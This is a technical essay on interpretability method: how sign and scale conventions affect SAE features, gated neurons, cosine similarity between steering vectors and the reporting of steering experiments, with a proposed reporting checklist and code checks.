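### The case for two features

The strongest objection to AbsTopK is that a signed feature represents opposite concepts with opposite directions, but on Chris Olah's account of features as rays, opposite concepts need not have opposite directions. Suppose "man" moves the activation by (2, 1) and "woman" by (−2, 1), where the second number reflects that both are people. An ordinary SAE can represent each word with one active feature. A signed SAE could use (1, 0) for gender and (0, 1) for people, but then each word needs two active features. Both dictionaries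 have two entries, but the ordinary SAE's activations are sparser.

If the displacements were exactly (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the signed SAE would need one entry instead of two, and each word would activate one feature either way. The second entry would not add information. A text about a man and a woman together might put the activation at (0, 0), and neither SAE could distinguish it from a text about no one. So the choice between one feature and two depends on how closely opposite concepts point in opposite directions, which can vary between concepts.

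Wieciech and colleagues ran a blinded audit in which judges tried to name an opposition between the two sides of a feature. The judges rarely could, either for the sign-aware SAE or for any other design tested, including pairs of features with almost exactly opposite vectors in ordinary SAEs. One feature had the name of a campaign group, Parent Revolution, on one side and words about media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. Many features did use both signs, up to 77% of them on SmolLM3's feed-forward output, but the researchers treat this as a measure of capacity because an SAE can pack two unrelated concepts into one feature.

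In a second experiment, the researchers intervened on the model and found that a single signed feature could steer it in both directions, while a pair of opposed ordinary features could not. A signed feature can therefore be useful for steering even if its positive and negative sides don't represent opposite meanings. The audit weakens Zhu's claim that ordinary SAEs routinely break up concepts such as male and female, though it covered only two fairly small models.

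### Which neurons have an arbitrary sign

Neurons, the units inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, raise the same question without any SAE. An ordinary ReLU neuron adds

ReLU(w_in · h) w_out

to the residual stream, where w_in holds its input weights and w_out is its output vector. If w_in · h is 3, the neuron adds 3 w_out. Negating both vectors changes the input score to −3, and the neuron adds nothing. The two versions are different functions, so the sign of a ReLU neuron is a fact about the model.

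Most recent models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, write the neuron's contribution as

Swish(w_gate · h) × (w_in · h) × w_out,

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The activation is the product of the first two factors. If the gate score is 2 and the linear score w_in · h is −3, Swish gives about 1.76, the activation is −5.28, and the neuron adds −5.28 w_out. Negating w_in and w_out together changes the activation to +5.28 and the output vector to −w_out, so the neuron adds exactly the same thing. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention, left over from the random weights at the start of training. The gate's sign is not, because Swish(−2) is about −0.24 and not −1.76.

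*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it works by adding −w_out. Someone who looked only at its highest positive activations would miss its main function, but would see it if the same neuron were stored with the opposite signs.

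Gerstner and Schütze sort each neuron's activations into four groups by the signs of the gate and linear scores. In the last layer of the model OLMo-7B, they examined a neuron whose output vector promotes "again" and whose two sets of input weights both point away from "again". Because the two sets of input weights were similar, they expected the scores to have the same sign and the activation to be mostly positive. Instead, 67.7% of activations were negative, with a positive gate score and a negative linear score. The finding that this neuron's activations are often negative fails the flip-and-rescale test, because negating w_in and w_out makes that 67.7% positive. The mismatch with the expected sign passes the test, because the flip also makes the two sets of input weights point in nearly opposite directions, so the expected activation becomes negative while most observed activations become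 positive.

They also found that, across a layer, neurons with a higher cosine between w_in and w_out had a positive gate score less often. This finding doesn't depend on the convention, because the flip negates both vectors, which leaves their cosine unchanged, and doesn't change the gate.

The scale of w_in is also arbitrary, since doubling it and halving w_out has no effect on the model. This affects any ranking of neurons by activation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If "weakest" refers to raw activation values, the same procedure would have switched off different neurons in a rescaled but equivalent model. The result would still show that this many activations can be switched off with little increase in loss. Multiplying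 each value by the length of w_out before ranking would make the ranking independent of this scale, and might show that even more activations can be switched off.

### Counting neurons by pole

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) challenged the common view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron has two.

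Counting both poles gives the same result whichever one the model's weights happen to make positive. However, if 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons with one main job at each pole can be lower. Suppose every neuron uses both poles. The other 10% of poles affect 20% of neurons if they all belong to different neurons, and 10% if they come in pairs, so between 80% and 90% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. These neurons have a single job overall only if the two jobs are the same. If the jobs differ in half of them, between 40% and 45% of all neurons have a single job.

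Such a neuron can be counted as one unit with two functions or as two units with one function each, depending on the purpose. Cammarata contrasts his estimate with much lower figures from 2023, including a median neuron interpretability score of 0 out of 14 in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. That model's ReLU neurons had only one pole, so poles are the fairer unit for this comparison, although the tools and scoring also differed. But someone who wants to predict the effect of switching off a neuron needs to know both of its functions.

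A count by pole can still combine different kinds of activation. The activation is positive when the gate and linear scores are both positive or both negative. In the "again" neuron, Gerstner and Schütze found no clear pattern when both scores were positive. When both were negative, the strongest activations came where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once". Swish never falls below about −0.28, so the largest activations usually come from a positive gate score, and the mixture matters most for weaker activations. Cammarata says his percentages depend on what counts as one job and how far down the range of activations one looks, and he regards them as a rough guide.

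Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, later grouped activations by the circuits that produce and use them. They report that, counting per neuron, a majority have only one such group or one that dominates the neuron's effects. A majority is a weaker claim than 90%, but it concerns a different model and defines a job differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of counting by pole. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

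Shone and Dunlap's measure does not require choosing a unit. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. A neuron's activation has only one sign at a time, so this measure would not count a neuron that contributes one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

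## Comparing two directions

Researchers often want to know how similar two directions are, such as vectors for one concept from two methods, or vectors for two behaviours. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine of u and v = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If u is (2, 1) and v is (2, −1), the dot product is 3 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

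| Change | u | v | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |
| Make u five times as long | (10, 5) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |
| Reverse u | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) | −0.6 |
| Halve the first number in both | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

Multiplying a whole vector by a positive number doesn't change its cosine with another vector, because the number cancels. Reversing one vector flips the sign of the cosine, and reversing both leaves it unchanged. Halving the first coordinate of both vectors only changes the unit for that coordinate, but it can make two fairly similar vectors perpendicular.

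### When the sign of a cosine means something

If the sign of either vector is arbitrary, the sign of their cosine is too, so the absolute value of the cosine is the right measure. Two PCA components with a cosine of −0.98 lie on almost the same line.

If labels fix the signs of both directions, taking the absolute value of their cosine loses information. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives each concept an order, such as English ⇒ French, so its sign has a meaning. Suppose the vectors E, F, G and S for a word in English, French, German and Spanish are perpendicular and equally long. English ⇒ French is F − E and French ⇒ German is G − F, so their cosine is −0.5, because F is added in one and subtracted in the other. French ⇒ German and French ⇒ Spanish both subtract F, and their cosine is +0.5. The paper's heat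 map of 27 concepts shows absolute values, which would make these two cases look identical. Absolute values are still enough for the paper's main question, which is whether unrelated concepts have values near zero.

With three or more directions, taking absolute values of the cosines can lose information even if the sign of each direction is arbitrary. Reversing one of three vectors changes the sign of two of their three pairwise cosines, so the product of the cosines keeps its sign. Reversing vectors therefore can't turn cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 into 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, although both sets have the same absolute values.

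### The cosine of −0.54

Venkatesh and Kurapath present their two sentiment vectors for Llama, one from a difference in means and one from PCA, as the most striking evidence that behaviour does not determine a unique steering vector.

Researchers built vectors for five traits in two models, using 50 pairs of contrasting prompts per trait. Classifiers then scored the steered text for each trait. The researchers compared two vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treated the vectors as equivalent if d was below 0.2. For the two sentiment vectors, d was 0.19.

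The minus sign in the paper's cosine of −0.54 comes from the PCA vector. The paper doesn't explain how that vector's sign was chosen and links no code that would show it. Because the paper defines v and −v as the same direction, cosines of −0.54 and +0.54 describe the same two directions. The same applies to the other two negative cosines among the ten it reports.

The steering experiment could have shown which end of the PCA vector is positive. If adding the vector had made the text more positive and subtracting it had made the text more negative, a cosine of −0.54 with another vector that also made the text more positive would be surprising. Establishing this would require an unsteered score and a run with the PCA vector reversed, but the comparison reports neither.

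A small d can also mean that neither vector did much, which can't be ruled out without an unsteered score. Suppose two vectors give average scores of 0.80 and 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so d is 0.15. Both vectors worked well if the unsteered score was 0.50, but had almost no effect if it was 0.79. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they don't report how large that shift is in classifier scores.

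The estimate of d = 0.19 is also too uncertain to establish equivalence. If the comparison used 100 prompts per vector, as the paper's first experiment did, the standard error is about 0.14 and the 95% confidence interval is about −0.09 to 0.47.

### Adding a perpendicular vector

In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v and compared steering with v to steering with the sum. The average d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they took as evidence that many different vectors have the same effect. But the angle between the two vectors depends on the length of v, which the paper doesn't state.

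| Length of v | Angle between v and the sum | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 10 | 6° | 0.995 |
| 40 | 1.4° | 0.9997 |

If v was long, the test compared a vector with a near copy of itself, and a small difference says little about identifiability.

The results also varied more than the averages indicate. The researchers compared v with the sum on several kinds of prompt, and d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those that produced the vectors. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifier's scores for these traits. However, d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance would make d smaller for a given difference.

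An appendix makes a fairer comparison by using a perpendicular vector as long as v. It measures distances between the model's next-token logits instead of classifier scores. For formality in Llama, adding v moved the logits by 119, and then adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 64. Across the five traits, the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as v did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. When the perpendicular vector is as long as v, the two steering vectors clearly do not produce the same output.

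Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count these results as support. The logits for v were closer to those for the sum than to those for a random vector of the same length, and the first distance was 0.47 to 0.73 times the second. But the random condition leaves out v, so the second distance includes the loss of v's effect as well as the random vector's own effect. If v and the other vector move the logits equally far in perpendicular directions, the ratio of the two distances is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73. When adjusted for the unequal effects in Llama, the same calculation reproduces all ten ratios to within 0.09. In thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to v anyway, so the main difference between the conditions is whether v is present.

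The perpendicular vector might still change a text's wording without making it more or less formal. The paper compares this effect to turbulence in a steady wind. Testing this weaker claim would require classifier scores for both vectors at equal lengths.

### What the null-space argument establishes

The theoretical part of the paper doesn't depend on these experiments. For a small steering vector v,

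change in logits ≈ J v,

where the matrix J, the Jacobian, gives the change in each logit per unit change in each entry of the activation. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which J v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v leaves the predicted change in the logits the same.

Two vectors with the same effect can even have a negative cosine. If the output depends only on the first number in an activation, (1, 2) and (1, −2) have identical effects and a cosine of −0.6. The reported result for sentiment could therefore be real, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

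The argument holds only for small steps, and J changes from prompt to prompt. Two vectors are equivalent in general only if their difference lies in the null space of J for every prompt. The size of that shared null space in a real model has to be measured.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of activation space has no effect on the output. They ran 200 prompts and found that the activations vary appreciably in between 57 and 139 directions. If they took one activation per prompt, the 200 activations could vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have shown no variation regardless of how the model works. Applying the paper's formula to its reported ranks also gives higher shares than the paper states, about 98.5% for Llama and 93% to 94% for Qwen.

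The count may also depend on the scale of the activations. The paper sets the cutoff at 0.01 in one place and at 1% of the largest value in another. With the fixed cutoff, multiplying every activation by ten could raise the count without changing the model. Yao and colleagues list rank computed with an absolute threshold among the quantities that need a fixed scale.

More seriously, pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not show that their estimate matches the null space of J.

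These objections do not undermine the local argument or the finding that the two extraction methods return different lines. But the claim that nearly opposite vectors had the same effect depends on an unstated sign convention, and the perturbation test depends on an unstated vector length.

### Cosines that depend on the coordinates

Fixing the sign leaves the choice of coordinates open. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying one entry of every user vector by a nonzero number and dividing the same entry of every item vector by that number leaves all predictions unchanged.

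| User | Item A | Item B | Predicted interest in A and B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.6 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.6 |

The data and the model's accuracy give no basis for choosing between these versions. Steck and colleagues prove that when the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

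The training penalty determines whether this freedom to rescale exists. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices allows it, because rescaling does not change the product. Separate penalties on the two matrices prevent it and make the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Their proofs cover linear models, and they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not test for them.

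Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training without constraining the vectors' length. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed the angles between them. Bouhsine argues that keeping every item vector at length 1 during training removes the ambiguity completely.

However, the proof has a gap. Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entry of each by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. With many items pointing in varied directions, no such rescaling would preserve every length, so the advice should usually work in practice.

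*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about any invertible linear change of coordinates, and recommends relying on quantities that such changes do not affect. In a language model, how freely the coordinates can be changed depends on where the vectors come from. In attention, a change to the keys can be offset exactly by a change to the queries, so the cosine between two keys can change without affecting the model's output. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by dropping tokens according to the cosines between their keys. Under KeyDiff, two versions of a model that compute the same function could drop different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method works, only that these cosines describe the model's computation.

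Entries in the residual stream can't be rescaled as freely, because most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. Doubling one entry would change the lengths of different activations by different proportions, and the next layer's weights could not undo that. The computation therefore depends partly on ordinary length, which is some reason to use ordinary cosines there, though it does not prove that they track meaning.

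Yao and colleagues object that researchers routinely use cosines to compare probe weights with steering vectors, even though a change of coordinates affects the two in opposite ways. These opposite changes cancel in the dot product, so the sign of the cosine stays the same, but its size depends on the coordinates.

### An inner product based on meaning

A language model computes each word's logit as the dot product of its final activation λ and that word's unembedding vector γ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ by Aγ and λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every logit exactly unchanged. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that training does not determine the angles between concepts.

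They propose choosing the angles on the basis of meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues look for an inner product, a rule that takes the place of the dot product, under which such concepts are perpendicular. They assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts vary independently. This leads them to

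⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The same result comes from whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products.

The principle does not fully determine this formula. In d dimensions, an inner product has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and making d separable concepts perpendicular fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d numbers set one scale for each concept, the same freedom as in the recommender example. Separable concepts stay perpendicular whatever the scales, but the cosine between two mixtures of them, such as (2, 1) and (2, −1), can be anything between −1 and 1, depending on the scales. Park and colleagues state that they have no principle for choosing the scales and use the simplest option.

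In LLaMA-2 7B, most of the 27 concepts were almost perpendicular to one another under this inner product, and related concepts stood out as exceptions. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, but not in Gemma-2B. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that the dot product partly works because gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense, even though the training objective does not require it.

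The main objection is that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the group's method for categories of words to made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories looked as perpendicular as real ones, and so did concepts built from random, untrained unembedding vectors. Part of the reason is that random vectors in high dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions.

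The critique also found that words for joy scattered around zero on a sadness axis, where its authors expected negative values. This result is weaker evidence, because opposite concepts need not have opposite directions.

The objection undermines the comparison with Gemma's ordinary dot products, since whitening would make most pairs perpendicular in Gemma too. Even the higher values for related concepts need a baseline. Two concepts that use the same words, as verb ⇒ past tense and verb ⇒ "-ing" form can, would have a cosine of up to 0.5 even if the word vectors were random. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats values near zero as a sign that concepts are separable. Supporting that interpretation would require a comparison with arbitrary concepts under the same whitening.

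Park and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. They multiplied the male ⇒ female vector by C⁻¹ and added it to the final activation. This made "queen" rather than "king" the most likely next word after "Long live the". On a set of similar prompts, it raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "king" and "King". A vector that was perpendicular to other concepts only because of whitening would not be expected to do this.

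All three authors of the 2023 paper have since moved away from a single fixed geometry. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure the distance between two final activations by how much the model's predictions differ. For a small change δ, the KL divergence is approximately

½ δᵀ C(λ) δ,

where C(λ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for each word. The 2023 inner product implies the same formula for changes to the final activation, except that it weights every word equally. On the newer account, the cosine between two steering vectors can differ from one prompt to the next. Neither paper settles the geometry of the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

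### Predicting one behaviour's effect on another

If two behaviours' vectors have a high cosine, we might expect steering one behaviour to affect the other. Raj tested this in the experiment that steered four models at seven depths with equal relative strength. The seven behaviours form 42 ordered pairs, which gives 1,176 measurements across the four models and seven depths.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation | p-value |
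|---|---|---|
| Signed cosine and signed effect | 0.290 | 0.0002 |
| Absolute cosine and absolute effect | 0.042 | 0.598 |

The signed correlation was positive in all four models, ranging from 0.214 to 0.372. A correlation of 0.29 means the two rankings share only about 8% of their variance, so the cosine is a poor substitute for running the experiment. Labels set the sign of every vector in this study, and dropping the signs removed nearly all of the cosine's predictive value. The cosine was of some use for predicting whether a second behaviour would rise or fall, but of almost no use for predicting how far it would move.

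The rank correlation of 0.29 depends somewhat on which answer counts as positive for each behaviour, a choice Raj states. Renaming refusal as compliance would reverse the signs of refusal's cosines with the other six behaviours. It would also reverse the signs of the measured effects, provided that adding and subtracting a vector have opposite effects at this strength. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 and an effect of 0.02 would become −0.3 and −0.02. The two values would agree as well as before, but the rank correlation could change because it compares each pair with all the others.

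The cosine between two directions is symmetric, which limits how well it can predict steering effects. Steering sycophancy may affect refusal more than steering refusal affects sycophancy, but the cosine is the same for both effects. So there are only 21 cosines to predict the 42 effects at each depth.

Raj's cosine also compares the wrong pair of vectors. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes a behaviour by the dot product of v with that behaviour's gradient, which lists how much the behaviour changes per unit of each activation entry. The cosine uses the second behaviour's steering vector in place of its gradient. The steering vector and the gradient can point in quite different directions, as a probe and a difference in means for the same concept often do.

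## What to report

Venkatesh and Kurapath could have made their cosine of −0.54 interpretable by stating in one sentence which end of the PCA vector was positive. For their perturbation test, they needed to report one number, the length of v. Most of the details readers need are as easy to report as these, because researchers already have them when they write the paper.

### A reporting list

| What to report | Reason |
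|---|---|
| The class that counts as positive | A plus or minus sign has no meaning without it |
| What fixed the sign, and on which examples and tokens | A rule in the software has no link to the concept, and a vote over a few examples can go wrong |
| Results for every test under that same sign, even an AUC below 0.5 | Choosing the sign again for each test hides context reversals |
| The vector's length, before and after any rescaling | The coefficient alone does not give the distance moved |
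| The typical activation length at that layer, and the tokens in the average | The same distance matters less to a longer activation |
| The coefficient, and the layers and tokens where it applies | Adding a vector at several layers multiplies the push |
| Any normalisation of activations or SAE features | Readers cannot convert feature values to the model's units without it |
| Results for adding, for subtracting and for no steering | A vector may work with only one sign |
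| The share of inputs that move the wrong way, for each sign | An average can hide them |
| Results for random vectors of equal length, with settings chosen by the same rule | A search over settings can make a useless vector look effective |

Few claims require reporting every row. Reporting a projection doesn't require the positive class or the coefficient, and reporting an AUC doesn't require the vector's length. Claims about steering require nearly every row.

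The token from which activations are read should also be reported, because the choice can change what a direction measures. Vicidomini ends every statement with a full stop and reads the activation there, so the token is the same for true and false statements. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer itself, and the AUC at the embedding layer, before the model has computed anything, averaged 0.534 across six models instead of the chance level of 0.5.

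### Existing practice that comes close

Some recent papers already follow much of this list. Kelkar and colleagues state in one sentence that their main vector points towards sycophancy, so negative coefficients reduce it.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, the audit that produced the apparent scaling law, proposes four controls as a standard: choosing settings on held-out data, reporting strength in relative terms, comparing the concept's vector with random vectors and a matched concept's vector (such as Tokyo's for Paris), and reporting confidence intervals alongside scores from shuffled labels or made-up concepts. These controls deal well with scale and selection, but they don't test what happens when the concept's vector is subtracted. The audit tried only zero and positive strengths, and comparing Paris's vector with Tokyo's doesn't test subtraction either, because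 Tokyo's vector is not the negative of Paris's.

Vicidomini's study is the best model for reporting a sign. It fits the line, the sign and the choice of layer on training data only, and never splits a true-false pair between training and test data. Its label permutation test, which swaps the labels at random, also gives a p-value. For B random relabellings,

p = (1 + number of relabellings that equal or beat the real AUC) / (B + 1).

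None of 200 relabellings reached the real AUC, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005. The test also takes little compute, because the activations don't depend on the labels and the model does not have to run again.

The same formula gives the number of random steering vectors a study needs. A vector that is no better than random has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating all n random ones. That chance is 17% with the five random vectors in the audit, 9% with Kelkar's ten and just under 5% with the 20 that Raj used for each setting. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 random vectors.

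Raj includes a table stating which answer counts as positive for each of the seven behaviours. For refusal, it is the answer that declines the request. Raj also reports the relative strength next to each coefficient and freezes every setting before the final test, so a failure on that test cannot lead to a new choice of settings. The frozen settings' average gain in behaviour was nearly the same on the selection data (0.125) and new data (0.124). Limits on side effects were less reliable. With a limit of three percentage points on benchmark losses, Raj froze 55 settings with a nonzero coefficient. On new data, 48 still had a gain clearly above zero, 44 stayed within the limit, and 40 did both.

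Raj's random vectors don't quite meet the last item on the list. Raj tested them at the layer and coefficient chosen for the real vector, and some of them might have done better at other settings. The choice of sign didn't give the real vector a similar advantage, because Raj decided in advance which sign should increase each behaviour.

### What software saves with a vector

Steering libraries save little of this information. According to steering-vectors' *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector*, the vector object in that Python library has only two fields, one for the vector at each layer and one for the layer type. It has no field for the model, the positive class, the training examples or the typical activation length. Users supply the coefficient when they apply the vector, and it defaults to 1. The library computes a difference in means by default, but users can substitute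 another method such as PCA, as steering-vectors' *Advanced usage* explains. Changing the method changes the rules that set the sign and length, but the saved object has the same two fields.

A developer guide in a copy of repeng describes a similar design, with a stored vector for each layer and a coefficient that users choose at run time. The library can also restore each activation's original length after steering, and users of that option need to report it. The *cvector-generator* example for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, sets the coefficient (0.8) and the layers (10 to 31) on the command line. In all three cases, the vector file alone does not fully specify the intervention.

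SAE libraries record more, probably because an SAE does not work properly on activations at the wrong scale. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* directs users to a configuration file that holds all the training settings, including the model, layer, dataset and activation normalisation. In one such file, BayesianMonster's *sae_lens_final / cfg.json*, decoder normalisation is off for an SAE on GPT-2 small, so its decoder vectors may not have length 1. Version 6 of SAELens removed that option and always weights the sparsity penalty by the decoder vector's length, so the library version is also worth reporting.

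The software in OpenMOSS's *Models* can store the average activation length in the same file as the weights. It rescales activations so that their typical length is the square root of the number of entries, or 64 for 4,096 entries. If the original average was 40, the scaling factor is 1.6, and a feature that contributes a vector of length 8 inside the SAE contributes one of length 5 in the model. Users can build this factor into the weights, but the library does not do so by default. The Hugging Face page for a set of Olmo 3 7B Think SAEs lists the input normalisation of each one, because some expect normalised activations and others expect raw ones.

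### Two checks for code

Two short tests can catch many sign and scale errors in steering code. If v is the vector and α the coefficient, the model's output should satisfy

output(v, α) = output(−v, −α)

output(v, α) = output(4v, α/4).

Comparing logits is best because random sampling of words doesn't affect them. A factor of four is convenient because computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying or dividing by four normally causes no rounding. The two outputs should then match exactly if the hardware repeats its calculations exactly. A factor of five would require a small tolerance for rounding.

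Suppose h = (3, 4), v = (2, 0) and α = 2. Correct code then gives (7, 4). The table shows three possible bugs.

| Code | Original | Flipped | Rescaled | Which check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (7, 4) | (7, 4) | (7, 4) | Neither |
| Ignores the coefficient's sign | (7, 4) | (−1, 4) | (7, 4) | Flip |
| Caps the coefficient at 1 | (5, 4) | (7, 4) | (7, 4) | Both |
| Scales v to length 1 | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (3.5, 4) | Rescale |

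Scaling v to length 1 is a bug only if the researcher did not intend it. If the coefficient is meant to be a length or a relative strength, the second check should rescale v alone, and the output should stay the same. For projection, which has no coefficient, both checks should change v alone.

The flip check also works for probes. It would reveal that the adapted representation engineering code never uses the stored sign, because flipping both the vector and that sign would reverse every score.

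Neither check can detect swapped labels. In steering-vectors' *train_steering_vector*, each training example is a pair with the positive text first. If someone reverses the order, the library returns −v, and both checks still pass because they only compare the code with itself. Scoring the training examples doesn't help either. For a difference in means, the examples labelled positive score higher on average than the others by v·v, which is positive even when the labels are wrong. A better test uses a few obvious examples that the programmer writes separately. "I loved this film" should score higher than "I hated this film", and adding the vector should make the model more likely to produce praise.

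The checks also do not detect a wrong layer, a wrong token or a wrong line, such as the one repeng returned when every positive prompt was the same. They pass if the steering code never runs, because all the outputs are then identical, so a programmer should also confirm that a nonzero coefficient changes the output.

For SAEs, a related check is to normalise an activation, reverse the normalisation and confirm that the result matches the original. Scaling errors occur in released software. In an older version of the documentation for saev, a library for SAEs on vision models, the developer warned of an unfixed bug in activation scaling and suggested turning the scaling off.

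Vicidomini used a stricter check, which compares the code with the model's own arithmetic. The program stops unless each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs add up to the change in the residual stream. On Gemma 2, the typical error was 94% because the program read the outputs before the model rescaled them and added them to the stream. Correcting this reduced the error to less than one part in ten million. Flipping or rescaling a vector would not have revealed the mistake.

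### An example entry

The entry below describes an invented sentiment vector. The model does not exist, and all the numbers are fictitious.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Example-8B, residual stream after layer 16 of 32 |
| Positive class | Favourable film reviews |
| Method and sign | Difference in means, favourable minus unfavourable, from 400 labelled pairs at the last token |
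| AUC with that sign | 0.91 on new film reviews, 0.86 on restaurant reviews, 0.31 on negated verdicts such as "not a good film" |
| Vector length | 6.0, not rescaled; typical length of a single difference, 15 |
| Activation length | Mean 48, standard deviation 4, over all tokens except the first in 1,000 reviews |
| Coefficient | +1.6 and −1.6, at every generated token, in one layer |
| Relative strength | 1.6 × 6.0 / 48 = 0.20 |
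| Normalisation | None |
| Selection rule | Size chosen from 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the largest combined gain on 200 separate prompts, with at most a 5% rise in perplexity; sign fixed in advance |
| Average probability of a favourable ending, 500 test prompts | 0.38 subtracting, 0.55 unsteered, 0.66 adding |
| Prompts that moved the wrong way | 12% subtracting, 18% adding |
| 99 random vectors of length 6.0, same selection rule | Average gain 0.01 subtracting and 0.00 adding; largest gain 0.07 and 0.06 |

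Readers can work out from this entry that subtracting the vector has a gain of 0.17 and adding it has a gain of 0.11. No random vector matched either gain, so p is 0.01 for each sign. The part of the effect that reverses with the sign is 0.14, and the part that does not is −0.03. The AUC of 0.31 shows a context reversal, which choosing the sign again would have hidden. Another researcher could store the vector at length 1, use a coefficient of 9.6, and get the same results.

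### Objections to a standard

A researcher can follow a stated convention and still reach a wrong conclusion. Vicidomini always made the true side of a direction positive. With a direction fitted on the output of one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, that layer's feed-forward part appeared to push true statements towards the true side. Its average contributions to true and false statements differed by +0.54 standard deviations. But the layer's output already includes the feed-forward contribution, which had pulled the fitted direction towards itself. When Vicidomini fitted the direction on the activation just before the feed-forward part, using the same sign convention, the difference became −1.17. Reporting the data used to fit each direction makes such a problem easier to find but cannot prevent it.

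Another objection is that no single unit of strength suits every architecture, and in some designs relative strength is hard even to define. If someone adds a vector to a feed-forward output in Gemma 2 before the rescaling step, that step largely fixes the length of the sum, so doubling an already long vector barely changes what reaches the residual stream. This is a good argument against requiring everyone to use relative strength, but a much weaker one against reporting the vector's length, the activation's length, the coefficient and where the vector was added, because readers can convert these into whichever unit suits the model.

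The most serious objection for exploratory work is the amount of computation required. The main part of Raj's search covered nine layers and eight nonzero coefficients, or 72 settings for each behaviour in each model. Giving 20 random vectors the same search would take 1,440 settings. A researcher who is trying out ideas can reasonably skip that, as long as they do not claim in the write-up that the effect is specific to the vector. Recording the sign, the lengths and the coefficient takes minutes, and the two code checks need only three runs of the model on a short prompt. A fair comparison also takes less computation if the researcher fixes the layer, the sign and the strength before looking at any results. Each random vector then needs only one setting, because no search was done for the real vector.
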